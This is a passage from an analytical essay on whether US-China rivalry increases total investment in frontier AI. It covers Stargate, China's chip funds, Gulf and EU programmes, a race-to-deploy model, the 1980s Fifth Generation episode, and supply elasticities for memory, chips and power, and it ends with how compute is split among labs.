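The project has moved more slowly than the word "immediately" suggested. In February, The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026) cited a report that disagreements among the private partners had stalled it. By April, according to Epoch AI, seven sites showed activity and more than 9 gigawatts were planned by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running. A site in Milam County, Texas, will cost an estimated $32.5 billion and had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate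 Milam* (2026).

The government is more involved in another OpenAI project, in southern Ohio. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease there in August 2026, and SoftBank's energy company plans to build a $33 billion gas power plant for the site, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The Department of Energy owns the land. Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), citing Heatmap News, reports that the administration is hurrying the environmental review. Marcellus Drilling News' *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (2026) reports that the plant was also among the first projects under a $550 billion trade deal in which Japan agreed to fund American industry in return for lower tariffs.

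The United States government brought outside money into AI infrastructure without spending much of its own. But it got the money by threatening Japan, an ally, with tariffs, and Japan would have owed the investment whether or not the United States was racing China. The race may have influenced the choice of a power plant for AI over another project.

Most of the Ohio project is still a plan. In November 2026 state regulators were considering the first 1.7 gigawatts of a planned 9.2, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026), and the first data-centre capacity is due in 2028. Analysts interviewed for Gearino's *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (2026) saw more potential pitfalls than promise.

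### China's chip and AI funds

China puts far more public money into its programmes. Its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The Ministry of Finance holds the largest stake in the 2024 round, and state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments also invested, according to Fortune (2024).

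The later rounds of China's chip fund fit the idea that rivalry attracts money, though observers disagree about which rivalry. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* connects them to two Western AI systems, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and ChatGPT. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* places the 2019 round amid rising technology tensions with the United States, and Fortune suggests that American chip restrictions may have encouraged the 2024 round. China started the fund before any of this happened, so it would probably have spent some money on chips anyway.

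The money also arrives slowly. The six large state banks, which are providing about a third of the 2024 round, said they expected to pay their shares over ten years. If everyone pays at that pace, the round provides less than $5 billion a year. The Big Fund is also selling some of its older holdings, so the state's net investment is smaller than the size of the new round.

In 2025 China also launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $9 billion. All of it came from the 2024 chip round, as Zhang (2025) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost. Adding the two funds together therefore counts this money twice. In October 2026 an official at the industry ministry said the AI fund had invested in a number of good projects, but did not name them or say how much they received, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

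The AI fund is also small next to other investment in Chinese AI. Companies in the sector raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). The Information reported that DeepSeek alone raised more than 50 billion yuan in a round that closed in June. The state may have mattered more earlier. ChinaTalk reports that between 2000 and 2023 nearly a quarter of the capital in government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, went to AI-related companies.

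CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes China as investing more narrowly, in manufacturing and consumer products, partly to avoid the risk of a bubble. If the two countries were simply matching each other, China would be trying to build as many large data centres as the United States.

### Gulf and European money

Abu Dhabi set up MGX, an investment company, in 2024. The emirate could have put the money into property or other industries, so in that sense it is new to AI. But MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which compete with one another, so it looks more like an investor that expects AI to be profitable than a government trying to beat a rival.

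Some of MGX's deals buy assets that already exist. In October 2025, MGX and partners including BlackRock and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. The money in such a deal goes to the sellers, so it adds to frontier inputs only if the buyers build more than the sellers would have, or if the sellers reinvest the proceeds in AI.

American export controls gave the Gulf states another reason to invest. In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of advanced chips. In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own. A country that controls scarce chips can therefore use them to attract money, although the Emirates also wanted the chips for themselves.

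The European Commission announced its InvestAI programme in February 2025, three weeks after Stargate. The headline figure was €200 billion, but €150 billion of it was pledges from companies and investors. The other €50 billion was to be public money. The Commission said its initial contribution would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, so that part was not new money. The plan set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories," data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but by the end of 2025 the Commission had not opened the formal competition to build them.

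The gigafactories would also be small by frontier standards. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply that each Nvidia chip there has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. Five gigafactories with such chips would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, less than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

### Why a rival can bring investment forward

Rivalry can also affect when a government invests. Suppose a government can build an AI system for $100 billion, and next year it will learn whether the system is worth $200 billion or $20 billion, which are equally likely. If it builds now, the system is worth $110 billion on average, so the expected profit is $10 billion. If it waits, it builds only in the good case and makes $100 billion half the time, so the expected profit is $50 billion. Uncertainty makes waiting valuable because the government can avoid building in the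 bad case.

Suppose that a rival could move first and take the whole prize. If the rival is certain to do so, waiting is worth nothing, and the government should build immediately. If the rival moves first with probability q, waiting is worth $50 billion × (1 − q). Building now is better only if q is above 80 percent, so a possible rival doesn't always end the delay.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies this reasoning to two states that could each deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The state that moves second keeps a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

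- Moving first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Moving second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so a state prefers to move first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Between these two values, each state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so.

For example, suppose I is $100 billion, π is 80 percent, D is $2 trillion, and the winner takes everything. Each state wants to move first if AGI is worth more than $125 billion, but deploying brings an expected gain only above $625 billion. If AGI is worth $400 billion, the leader expects to lose $180 billion and the follower $400 billion. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but neither can count on the other to hold back.

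The outcome depends heavily on how much of the prize the follower keeps and how safe each state thinks the two systems are. If the follower kept a quarter of the prize, the value at which states start to race would double to $250 billion. If each state thought its own system was 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent, they would race even if AGI were worth nothing economically, because each would want to prevent the other from deploying first.

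Tan's model explains early deployment but not higher spending, because the cost I is fixed. Sequoia similarly argues that rivalry changes the speed of investment more than its size. Tan also cites the economist Helen Weeds, who found that with enough uncertainty, both competitors may wait even when the winner takes all. Companies, not states, would pay for one of Tan's examples of the race between states, a $100 billion supercomputer planned by Microsoft and OpenAI.

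### Does talk of a race win support for spending?

It is unclear whether politicians can fund AI more easily by describing it as a race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), a survey experiment, is the most direct test. The researchers told all participants that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning, then gave some of them a short article. An article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China barely changed support for spending more on military AI, while one warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced that support by 27 percent.

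The comparison group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show whether the word "race" raises support. It shows only that a further argument for winning added little support. The question was also about military AI, not data centres or frontier labs.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, however, only 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI weapons, compared with 53 percent when asked to suppose that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup did not randomly assign people to the two questions, and people who support matching a rival's weapons may not support trying to win a commercial race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters in a 2026 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its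 lead.

Rivalry may increase inputs other than money, such as data. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomized experiment in which internet users in China were reminded of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions. The reminders made them more willing to share personal data with private companies, apparently out of nationalism. However, the experiment measured what people said they would do, and frontier labs may not need that kind of data.

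Officials may respond to talk of a race more than voters do. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That is one expert's impression, but it would help explain why companies seeking permits or contracts talk about China so often.

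### The Fifth Generation scare

A similar race began in 1982, when Japan's trade and industry ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. American and European governments feared that Japan would dominate computing as it was beginning to dominate memory chips, and they and their companies started their own programmes.

| Programme | Budget | Who paid |
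| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | About $400 million | Government |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Defense Department |
| MCC, US, from 1983 | Roughly $50–75 million a year | Member companies |
| Alvey, Britain, 1983–1988 | £350 million | Government £200 million, industry £150 million |
| ESPRIT, Europe, first phase, 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's forerunner) | European Community and participants, half each |

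At the exchange rates of the time, and counting five years of MCC, the four responses cost about $3 billion, roughly seven times what Japan spent. Not all of that was due to Japan, since European companies were also losing ground to IBM, and managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already wanted a larger computing programme. But the Japanese plan helped DARPA's managers win support for it. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes the $1 billion as extra spending on computer research, so rivalry probably did add money in this case.

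The results were modest compared with the goals. Japan built specialised machines with up to 512 processors for reasoning by formal logic, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry made the project's software free to anyone. MCC, a research consortium of American computer and chip companies, started Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Alvey and ESPRIT got companies and universities to work together but did not make European computer makers competitive with American and Japanese ones.

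The American programme did more to advance the frontier. Roland and Shiman conclude that it had significant technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence. DARPA funded early self-driving vehicles and Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon University system that could recognise continuous speech from people it had not been trained on.

Today's AI systems, however, descend mainly from neural networks, which received little of the money from the race. Most of it went to approaches that looked promising at the time, such as formal logic and rules written by experts. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, the method labs still use to train neural networks. They thanked the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation for funding.

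Extra money is more likely to advance the frontier today than in the 1980s, because labs now have good evidence that more computing power improves their models. Back then nobody knew which method would work, and spending a billion dollars couldn't settle the question. But the episode also suggests that a race can steer money towards the same approaches. If progress now depends on an idea that the leading labs aren't pursuing, countries that copy each other's programmes may all miss it.

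### What rivalry between states takes away

Competing governments also try to reduce each other's inputs. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model two countries that each try to get more chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while degrading the other's supply. The model is qualitative, so it doesn't show whether the gains are larger than the losses.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If factories are already producing as many chips as they can, a chip that China can't buy will probably go to someone else, so the total supply stays the same. The controls destroy value when a company can no longer sell products it has already made. In early 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supply commitments after the government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Lost sales also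 leave chip makers with less to spend on new designs and factories.

Replacing foreign suppliers may be a larger cost. The 2024 round of China's Big Fund is increasingly investing in chip-making equipment, materials, advanced packaging and computing chips, according to TrendForce (2026). Companies elsewhere already make most of these things, often better. A total of the money that rivalry attracts would include all of this investment, although much of it replaces supplies that rivalry cut off. The investment could still add to the world's chip supply in the long run.

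Closed markets create similar duplication in AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. If two models of similar quality each cost $10 billion to train, customers in two closed markets have to cover $20 billion, while a single open market could need only one of the models. Two competing models in an open market would also cost $20 billion, but each lab could sell to everyone and would find it easier to pay for its next model.

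These losses do not necessarily slow the frontier, because American labs lead it and controls may leave more chips for them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, put China's share of the world's AI computing power at around 12 percent, so American labs' supply would grow only modestly even if they got all of it. The frontier also loses whatever Chinese labs would have discovered and published with better equipment.

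### One national project

Fear of China could also lead the United States to merge its labs. In November 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much computing power such a project could use by the end of 2027.

Berg and Ho estimated the size of the training run in two ways. If the government spent the same share of national output on the project as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, the project would have about $244 billion a year. Three years of this funding would pay for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 6,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. Alternatively, the project could take over most of the AI chips in the United States. Projecting Nvidia's sales forward, they estimated that these chips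 would be equivalent to 27 million H100s and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, which Berg and Ho thought the government could secure by giving the project priority over other users.

Private spending has grown enough to change the comparison. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about three times the Apollo figure of $244 billion a year in 2026, although not all of it on AI. A government that replaced their budgets with that amount would shrink the pool, so it would have to add its money to theirs to enlarge it. Stargate's seven sites alone would have the equivalent of about 18 million H100s if the partners finish them, mostly by the end of 2028. That is two thirds of what Berg and Ho estimated for the entire national project a year earlier.

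Most of the gain from a national project would therefore come from combining what the labs already have. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress in scaling forward by about a year. By that estimate, competition between American labs would put more computing power behind the best system than consolidation would only if it multiplied the total by more than four or five. This threshold is higher than the threefold increase in the earlier example with five labs because Berg and Ho also count chips that no leading lab controls.

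The estimate shows what is physically possible. It assumes political support, ample investment and a project that could use nearly all the chips for one training run. Companies now use many of those chips to serve customers, whose payments help fund the next data centres. If a national project took the chips for longer than a few months, the government would have to replace the lost revenue or accept lower private investment.

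## Does more money buy more chips and power?

A national project could take over existing chips, but competing companies have to buy theirs. They buy from the same few suppliers, so part of what each one adds to its budget may only raise prices for all of them. In April 2026 Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion on capital goods that year, 61 percent more than in 2025. About $25 billion of that came from higher prices for memory and other components, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At the old prices the increase would have been about 40 percent, so roughly a third of the extra money went to higher prices. Microsoft later lowered its figure to about $175 billion, but CFO Dive attributes this to a change in how the company accounts for its buildings and leases.

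### From dollars to quantities

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. If it has a constant value e, quantity is proportional to the price raised to the power e. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 + e. When spending rises by a factor m:

- The price rises by a factor of m^(1/(1 + e)).
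- The quantity rises by a factor of m^(e/(1 + e)).

The table shows what happens when spending doubles, and how much spending has to grow to triple the quantity.

| Supply elasticity | Price rise when spending doubles | Quantity rise when spending doubles | Spending needed to triple the quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 74% | 15% | 243 times as much |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 9 times as much |
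| 4 | 15% | 74% | 3.9 times as much |

If competition among the five labs has to triple total computing power to beat a merged lab, then with an elasticity of 1 it has to raise spending ninefold.

The formula assumes that all buyers pay the same price, that the product doesn't improve, and that suppliers' costs change only with the amount they produce. But chips improve every year, and large buyers often have contracts that limit what they pay. The formula also covers one input at a time, whereas a server needs all its parts. In the second quarter of 2026, American cloud companies accumulated unused memory because they couldn't get enough ordinary processors to finish their servers, according to DRAMeXchange.

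Chip supply responds more to higher prices when manufacturers have more time. Within a month, a manufacturer can do little more than sell its stock. Within a year it can fit more machines into its existing buildings, and within several years it can construct new ones. Fortune (2026) describes a recurring cycle among memory makers in which prices jump, manufacturers overinvest, and the new supply makes prices collapse.

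### Memory

DRAM is the fast working memory in computers, phones and AI servers. Its manufacturers' quarterly revenue more than quadrupled in a year, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Evertiq, *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to $192.6 billion a year later (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). Yet in June 2026 Micron, one of those manufacturers, expected the industry to ship only about 20 to 25 percent more memory that year, measured in bits, according to Dolphin Research's notes on Micron's earnings call.

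Buyers were therefore paying about 4.7 times as much for about 1.2 times as much memory. The average price per bit had risen by a factor of about 3.8, which implies a supply elasticity of around 0.16. At that elasticity, doubling spending brings only 10 percent more memory. This is a rough estimate. Manufacturers fit more bits on each wafer (the silicon disc from which they cut chips) every year whatever the price, so the response to price may be even weaker. But some of the higher price pays for better products, such as the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside AI processors, which biases the estimate downward.

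New factories will add memory capacity slowly. Rißka writes in *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail* that a memory maker needs four to five years to double its capacity. He cites an analyst's estimate that the four largest manufacturers could go from about 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 4.8 million at the end of 2030. If prices stayed at their current level throughout those four years, the supply elasticity would be roughly 0.7, and doubling spending would bring about a third more memory, though some of those factories would have been built anyway.

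Manufacturers and analysts disagree about how long the shortage will last. Samsung expects it to worsen in 2027 and continue through 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung*. The company has a reason to predict a long shortage, since it is asking customers to sign contracts for several years. The research firm TrendForce also expects DRAM to stay scarce in 2027, but says prices may level off in the second half of the year. It expects an oversupply of NAND flash, the memory used for storage, and falling NAND prices from the second quarter, as 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' worries that DRAM will also be oversupplied.

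If memory prices keep rising, they could absorb most of the growth in AI spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure would rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027, but the amount left for everything except memory would fall from $105 to $95.

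Those shares are probably too high. If memory made up 47 percent of Microsoft's $190 billion, it would cost $89 billion. Even if the whole $25 billion effect came from memory, higher prices would have raised that bill by only about 40 percent, while the market average almost quadrupled. Long-term contracts could explain part of the gap, since nearly half of all DRAM purchases have price ceilings, according to Evertiq. TrendForce also lowered its forecasts of 2027 memory revenue in November.

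### Why memory makers are expanding

Micron's expansion tests the claim that suppliers build more when several customers compete. The company has many customers, but it still asked them for guarantees. *美光电话会*, 鲍's Chinese account of the company's earnings call, reports that by the end of September 2026 Micron had signed 26 long-term agreements, worth about $150 billion, that require customers to pay whether or not they take the memory. Customers had put up $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Micron planned to spend about $25 billion on capital goods in six months and more in the following six, with most of the increase going to new buildings. Its chief financial officer said the long-term contracts had made demand predictable enough to justify the spending.

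So Micron expanded because of guaranteed orders, and a single lab with enough money could have signed the same guarantees. Having several customers protects a supplier only if they don't all cut back together. AI companies probably would, because disappointing news about AI revenue would affect all of them.

Competition may also have made customers willing to sign supply contracts in advance. A cloud company that expects its rivals to reserve memory for 2028 has a strong reason to reserve some first. More than three quarters of Micron's 2027 output already had buyers by September, and most negotiations were about 2028. A lone buyer would feel less pressure to put down a deposit two years ahead.

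Competing buyers can also make demand look larger than it is. Rißka reports that customers are asking the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix for about five times what it now produces, and that the company can at most double its output by 2030. Customers who expect to receive only part of an order have reason to ask for more than they need, so suppliers may not trust such requests without a deposit.

### Chip fabrication and packaging

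Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI processors, but TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. It also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one unit. DRAMeXchange reports that TSMC had 71 percent of the contract chip-making market in the third quarter of 2025, and that it sold more wafers than in the previous quarter at a higher average price. The price rose partly because newer kinds of chip cost more to make, not only because of scarcity.

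Klein finds that companies further up the supply chain have started to invest more in response to the shortage of AI processors and memory. The six largest hyperscalers tripled their quarterly capital expenditure between the start of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Most of the additional money has gone to six companies: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Many competing buyers or one very large buyer could equally have caused the shortage Klein describes.

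TSMC has expanded more cautiously than its customers. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion on capital goods that year, about a third more than in 2025, while the four largest hyperscalers' spending is growing by about three quarters. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that he was nervous about the amount and had spent months checking with cloud companies that demand was real. He worried about whether total demand for AI would last, and having more customers would not remove that risk.

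Even so, the supply of AI processors has been easier to expand than that of memory. AI is only one of its markets, so TSMC can make more AI chips by giving other products a smaller share of its factories.

### Gas turbines and grid connections

The supply of electricity may respond even more slowly. Power companies now wait five to seven years for a new gas turbine, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). A data-centre developer who offers more money may be able to take someone else's place in the queue, but a turbine ordered today won't produce electricity before 2031. Solar and wind farms take less time to build, though permits and local opposition can delay them for years. Every new plant also needs a connection to the grid.

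PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a later year. Its demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2,000 megawatts, largely because of data centres. The July 2026 auction for that year attracted about 525 megawatts of new supply, roughly a quarter of the increase.

Crosier and colleagues argue that power supply could lag even if turbines were easy to get, because new plants reduce the profits of old ones. Suppose a company owns 60 gigawatts of plants and sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, so it earns $2.4 million an hour. If adding another gigawatt lowers the price to $39.20, the company sells more electricity but earns about $9,000 an hour less, even before paying for the new plant.

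In a model of the Texas market built to see how much this matters, data centres start with 8 gigawatts of demand and add 6 gigawatts a year. Other demand starts at 55 gigawatts and grows by 3 percent a year, and the wholesale price starts at $30.

| New power plants | Wholesale price after six years |
| --- | --- |
| None | About $50 |
| Added at roughly the pace of 2015–2025 | $33 on average |
| Chosen by an owner maximising its own profit | $46–49 |

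The first figure comes from putting six years into the model's price formula. The profit-maximising owner's price is so close to that figure that the owner must be building very little.

This result depends on the unusual assumption that one investor owns all the power plants in the market. In the example above, a newcomer without any plants would earn $39,200 an hour from the extra gigawatt and would not care that the incumbent earned less. Texas has many power companies, so supply should respond more than it does in the model. Crosier and colleagues also stop counting revenue after six years, which makes late investments look worthless even though power plants run for decades. The turbine queue and the PJM auction are stronger evidence that power is slow to respond.

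The model suggests that competition among suppliers could matter more than competition among labs. The electricity supplier in the model reacts to total demand and price, not to how many companies want the electricity. One customer with a long contract can be enough to justify a new plant, as with the $33 billion gas plant that SoftBank plans for OpenAI's site in Ohio. If rivalry between labs helps, it does so by making them willing to sign such contracts sooner.

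### How much of the money became computing power

Despite these bottlenecks, computing power grew much faster than spending in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose about 70 percent that year, while newly installed computing power was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. The world's total stock of computing power tripled.

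The difference comes partly from better chips. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has historically bought about 30 percent more computing power each year. Spending 1.7 times as much on chips that are 1.3 times as cost-effective buys 2.2 times as much new computing power. The rest of the growth may have come from companies spending a larger share of their budgets on AI chips, or from errors in the estimates. Either way, higher prices did not use up most of the extra money in 2025.

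By the end of the year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but not all of them were running. The number running was 16 million if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Installation can be faster than that, and CoreWeave cut its time from about three months to weeks during 2025.

Supply tightened in 2026. By May, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30 percent. Epoch AI thinks heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic probably caused the increase. It still expected the world's computing power to grow two- to threefold over the year, but it made that forecast before most of the year's rise in memory revenue.

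Some of this growth would probably have happened without rivalry, because chips would have improved anyway. Rivalry's contribution is the additional computing power that the extra money bought. If rivalry accounted for half of the spending and the supply elasticity was 1, there would have been 29 percent fewer chips without it. For memory, with an elasticity of 0.16, the reduction would have been only 9 percent. The same spending has a larger effect over several years, as factories add capacity.

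### Supply taken from other users

AI companies can get more chips and power by outbidding other users, even if no one produces more. TrendForce reported in March 2026 that DRAM makers were moving capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and servers, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Later that year, the only Micron unit to ship less than before was the one selling memory for PCs and other consumer devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Moving capacity to HBM can even reduce the world's total memory output, because HBM needs much more silicon per bit than ordinary memory.

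Electricity and land can also shift from other users to data centres. In the Texas model, data centres' share of electricity use rises from 13 percent to 28 percent in six years if power plants open at their recent pace, partly because other users cut back more than data centres do when prices rise. Axios points out that a data centre may occupy land that would otherwise have held a warehouse, and that AI companies' borrowing can raise interest rates for everyone else.

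For the frontier, a memory chip that would have gone into a phone is as useful as a new one. Diversion therefore supports the mobilization argument, although society loses the phone. But it gets harder as AI's share of a market grows. If AI buys a share a of the total, the elasticity of supply to AI is

(e + (1 − a)d)/a,

where e is the elasticity of total supply and d is the percentage by which other users cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. Suppose e is 0.2 and d is 0.3. When AI buys a quarter of the total, the elasticity of supply to AI is 1.7, and doubling AI spending brings 55 percent more. When AI buys 80 percent, the elasticity falls to about 0.3, and doubling brings only 19 percent more. Early rounds of the race could therefore have bought much more hardware per dollar than later ones will. PC and phone makers are already close to the limit of what they can pay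 for memory, according to Evertiq.

Some of the money only moves chips from one frontier lab to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre (equivalent to about 300,000 H100s) and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic much more computing power, but it adds to the frontier labs' total only if xAI spends the rent on new chips.

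### When one buyer sets the price

A single large buyer might get more for its money. In May 2025 Nvidia was the first company to negotiate 2026 memory purchases with the three main manufacturers. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that buyers had more bargaining power than sellers at the time, and that early prices for high-bandwidth memory were significantly lower than in 2025. A few months later, cloud companies needed more servers than expected and started buying memory for the next two years. Shortages spread and manufacturers raised their prices sharply. Nvidia's size probably helped it, but it also negotiated before demand jumped, so it's unclear how much of the discount came from having fewer buyers.

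Micron's accounts show how much a buyer with more bargaining power could hope to save. Its gross margin reached 87 percent in the quarter that ended in early September 2026, meaning that memory it sold for $100 cost $13 to produce. The company had $33 billion of cash left after its investments that quarter, and it plans to return excess cash to shareholders over time. Money that AI companies spend because they fear each other can therefore go to Micron's shareholders instead of paying for factories. A lone lab that bargained the price down could not buy more memory than had been made, but it could spend the savings on other inputs or pay Micron to build more.

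A lone lab might also buy less. Suppose a unit of memory is worth $100 to every lab and the supply elasticity is 1. Competing labs bid the price up to $100. A lone lab stops buying when the price reaches $50, because each extra unit raises the price of all the others. It gets half as much memory as the competing labs combined, for a quarter of the money.

With an elasticity of 1, a lone lab would buy half as much memory as competing labs would buy in total, which is still more than the leading lab would have if it held a third of that total. The lone lab would have more at any constant elasticity e, because it would buy (e/(1 + e))^e times the competitors' total, which never falls below 37 percent. For the leader to have more memory than the lone lab, competition would have to make memory more valuable to each lab, for example because a lab that fell behind would lose customers. With an elasticity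 of 1, a unit would have to be worth more than one and a half times as much to each competing lab as to a lone one.

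## How much is lost when the pool is split between labs?

Competing labs may have more computing power between them than a single lab would have bought, yet the best system may still have less behind it. Let M be the number of times larger the total inputs are because of the rivalry, and let s be the leading lab's share of them. Let k be the fraction of its rivals' work that reaches the leader as useful knowledge it did not already have. If a single lab would have had 1 unit of inputs, the leader has Ms units of its own and learns the equivalent of kM(1 − s) from its rivals. Competition therefore speeds up the frontier when

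M[s + k(1 − s)] > 1.

Suppose rivalry multiplies total capital by M and splits it equally among three labs. If the labs learn nothing from each other, M must exceed 3 for the leader to have more than a single lab would. If half of the rivals' work reaches the leader (k = 0.5), M only has to exceed 1.5. Doubling the total would then give the leader the equivalent of 2 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 1.33 units, a third more than the single lab.

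The formula counts a rival's useful finding as a full replacement for the research the leader would have needed to reach the same finding. That is reasonable for experiments, but knowledge can't replace the chips that train the final model or serve customers.

### Computing power by lab

The five leading labs are not equal. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025. For each lab, the last two columns show how large M would have to be if that lab had the best system.

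| Lab | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | M needed if k = 0 | M needed if k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 10.0 | 1.8 |

The lab with the most chips doesn't always have the best model, so the leader's share could be well below OpenAI's 28 percent. A smaller share would make a big difference to how much is lost if labs learn nothing from each other. It would hardly matter if half of the rivals' work reached the leader, because most of what the leader could use would then come from the others. The loss therefore depends more on k, the fraction of rivals' work that reaches the leader, than on the exact shares.

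The shares are uncertain. If DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their medians, it would hold 36 percent, and without any learning M would have to exceed 2.8. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI described its competitor to investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters as much data-centre capacity as OpenAI, although Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

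The labs' shares have also changed since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

### Research, training and customers

Labs also differ in how much of their computing power goes to research. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic with two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, using spending figures that Epoch AI compiled from company filings and press reports.

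| Lab | Period | Research and training | Serving customers | Share for research and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s for research and training. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's research spending that DeepMind was using roughly 1 million. If Anthropic split its chips between research and other uses the way it split its spending, it was using about 700,000. The three labs were therefore closer in research computing power than in total computing power, and DeepMind may have been using more for research than OpenAI.

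No comparable figures exist for Meta and SpaceXAI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI companies track how they distribute their computing power and that governments set up systems for collecting these figures confidentially. A government could use them to calculate the leader's share of research inputs instead of guessing it from the total.

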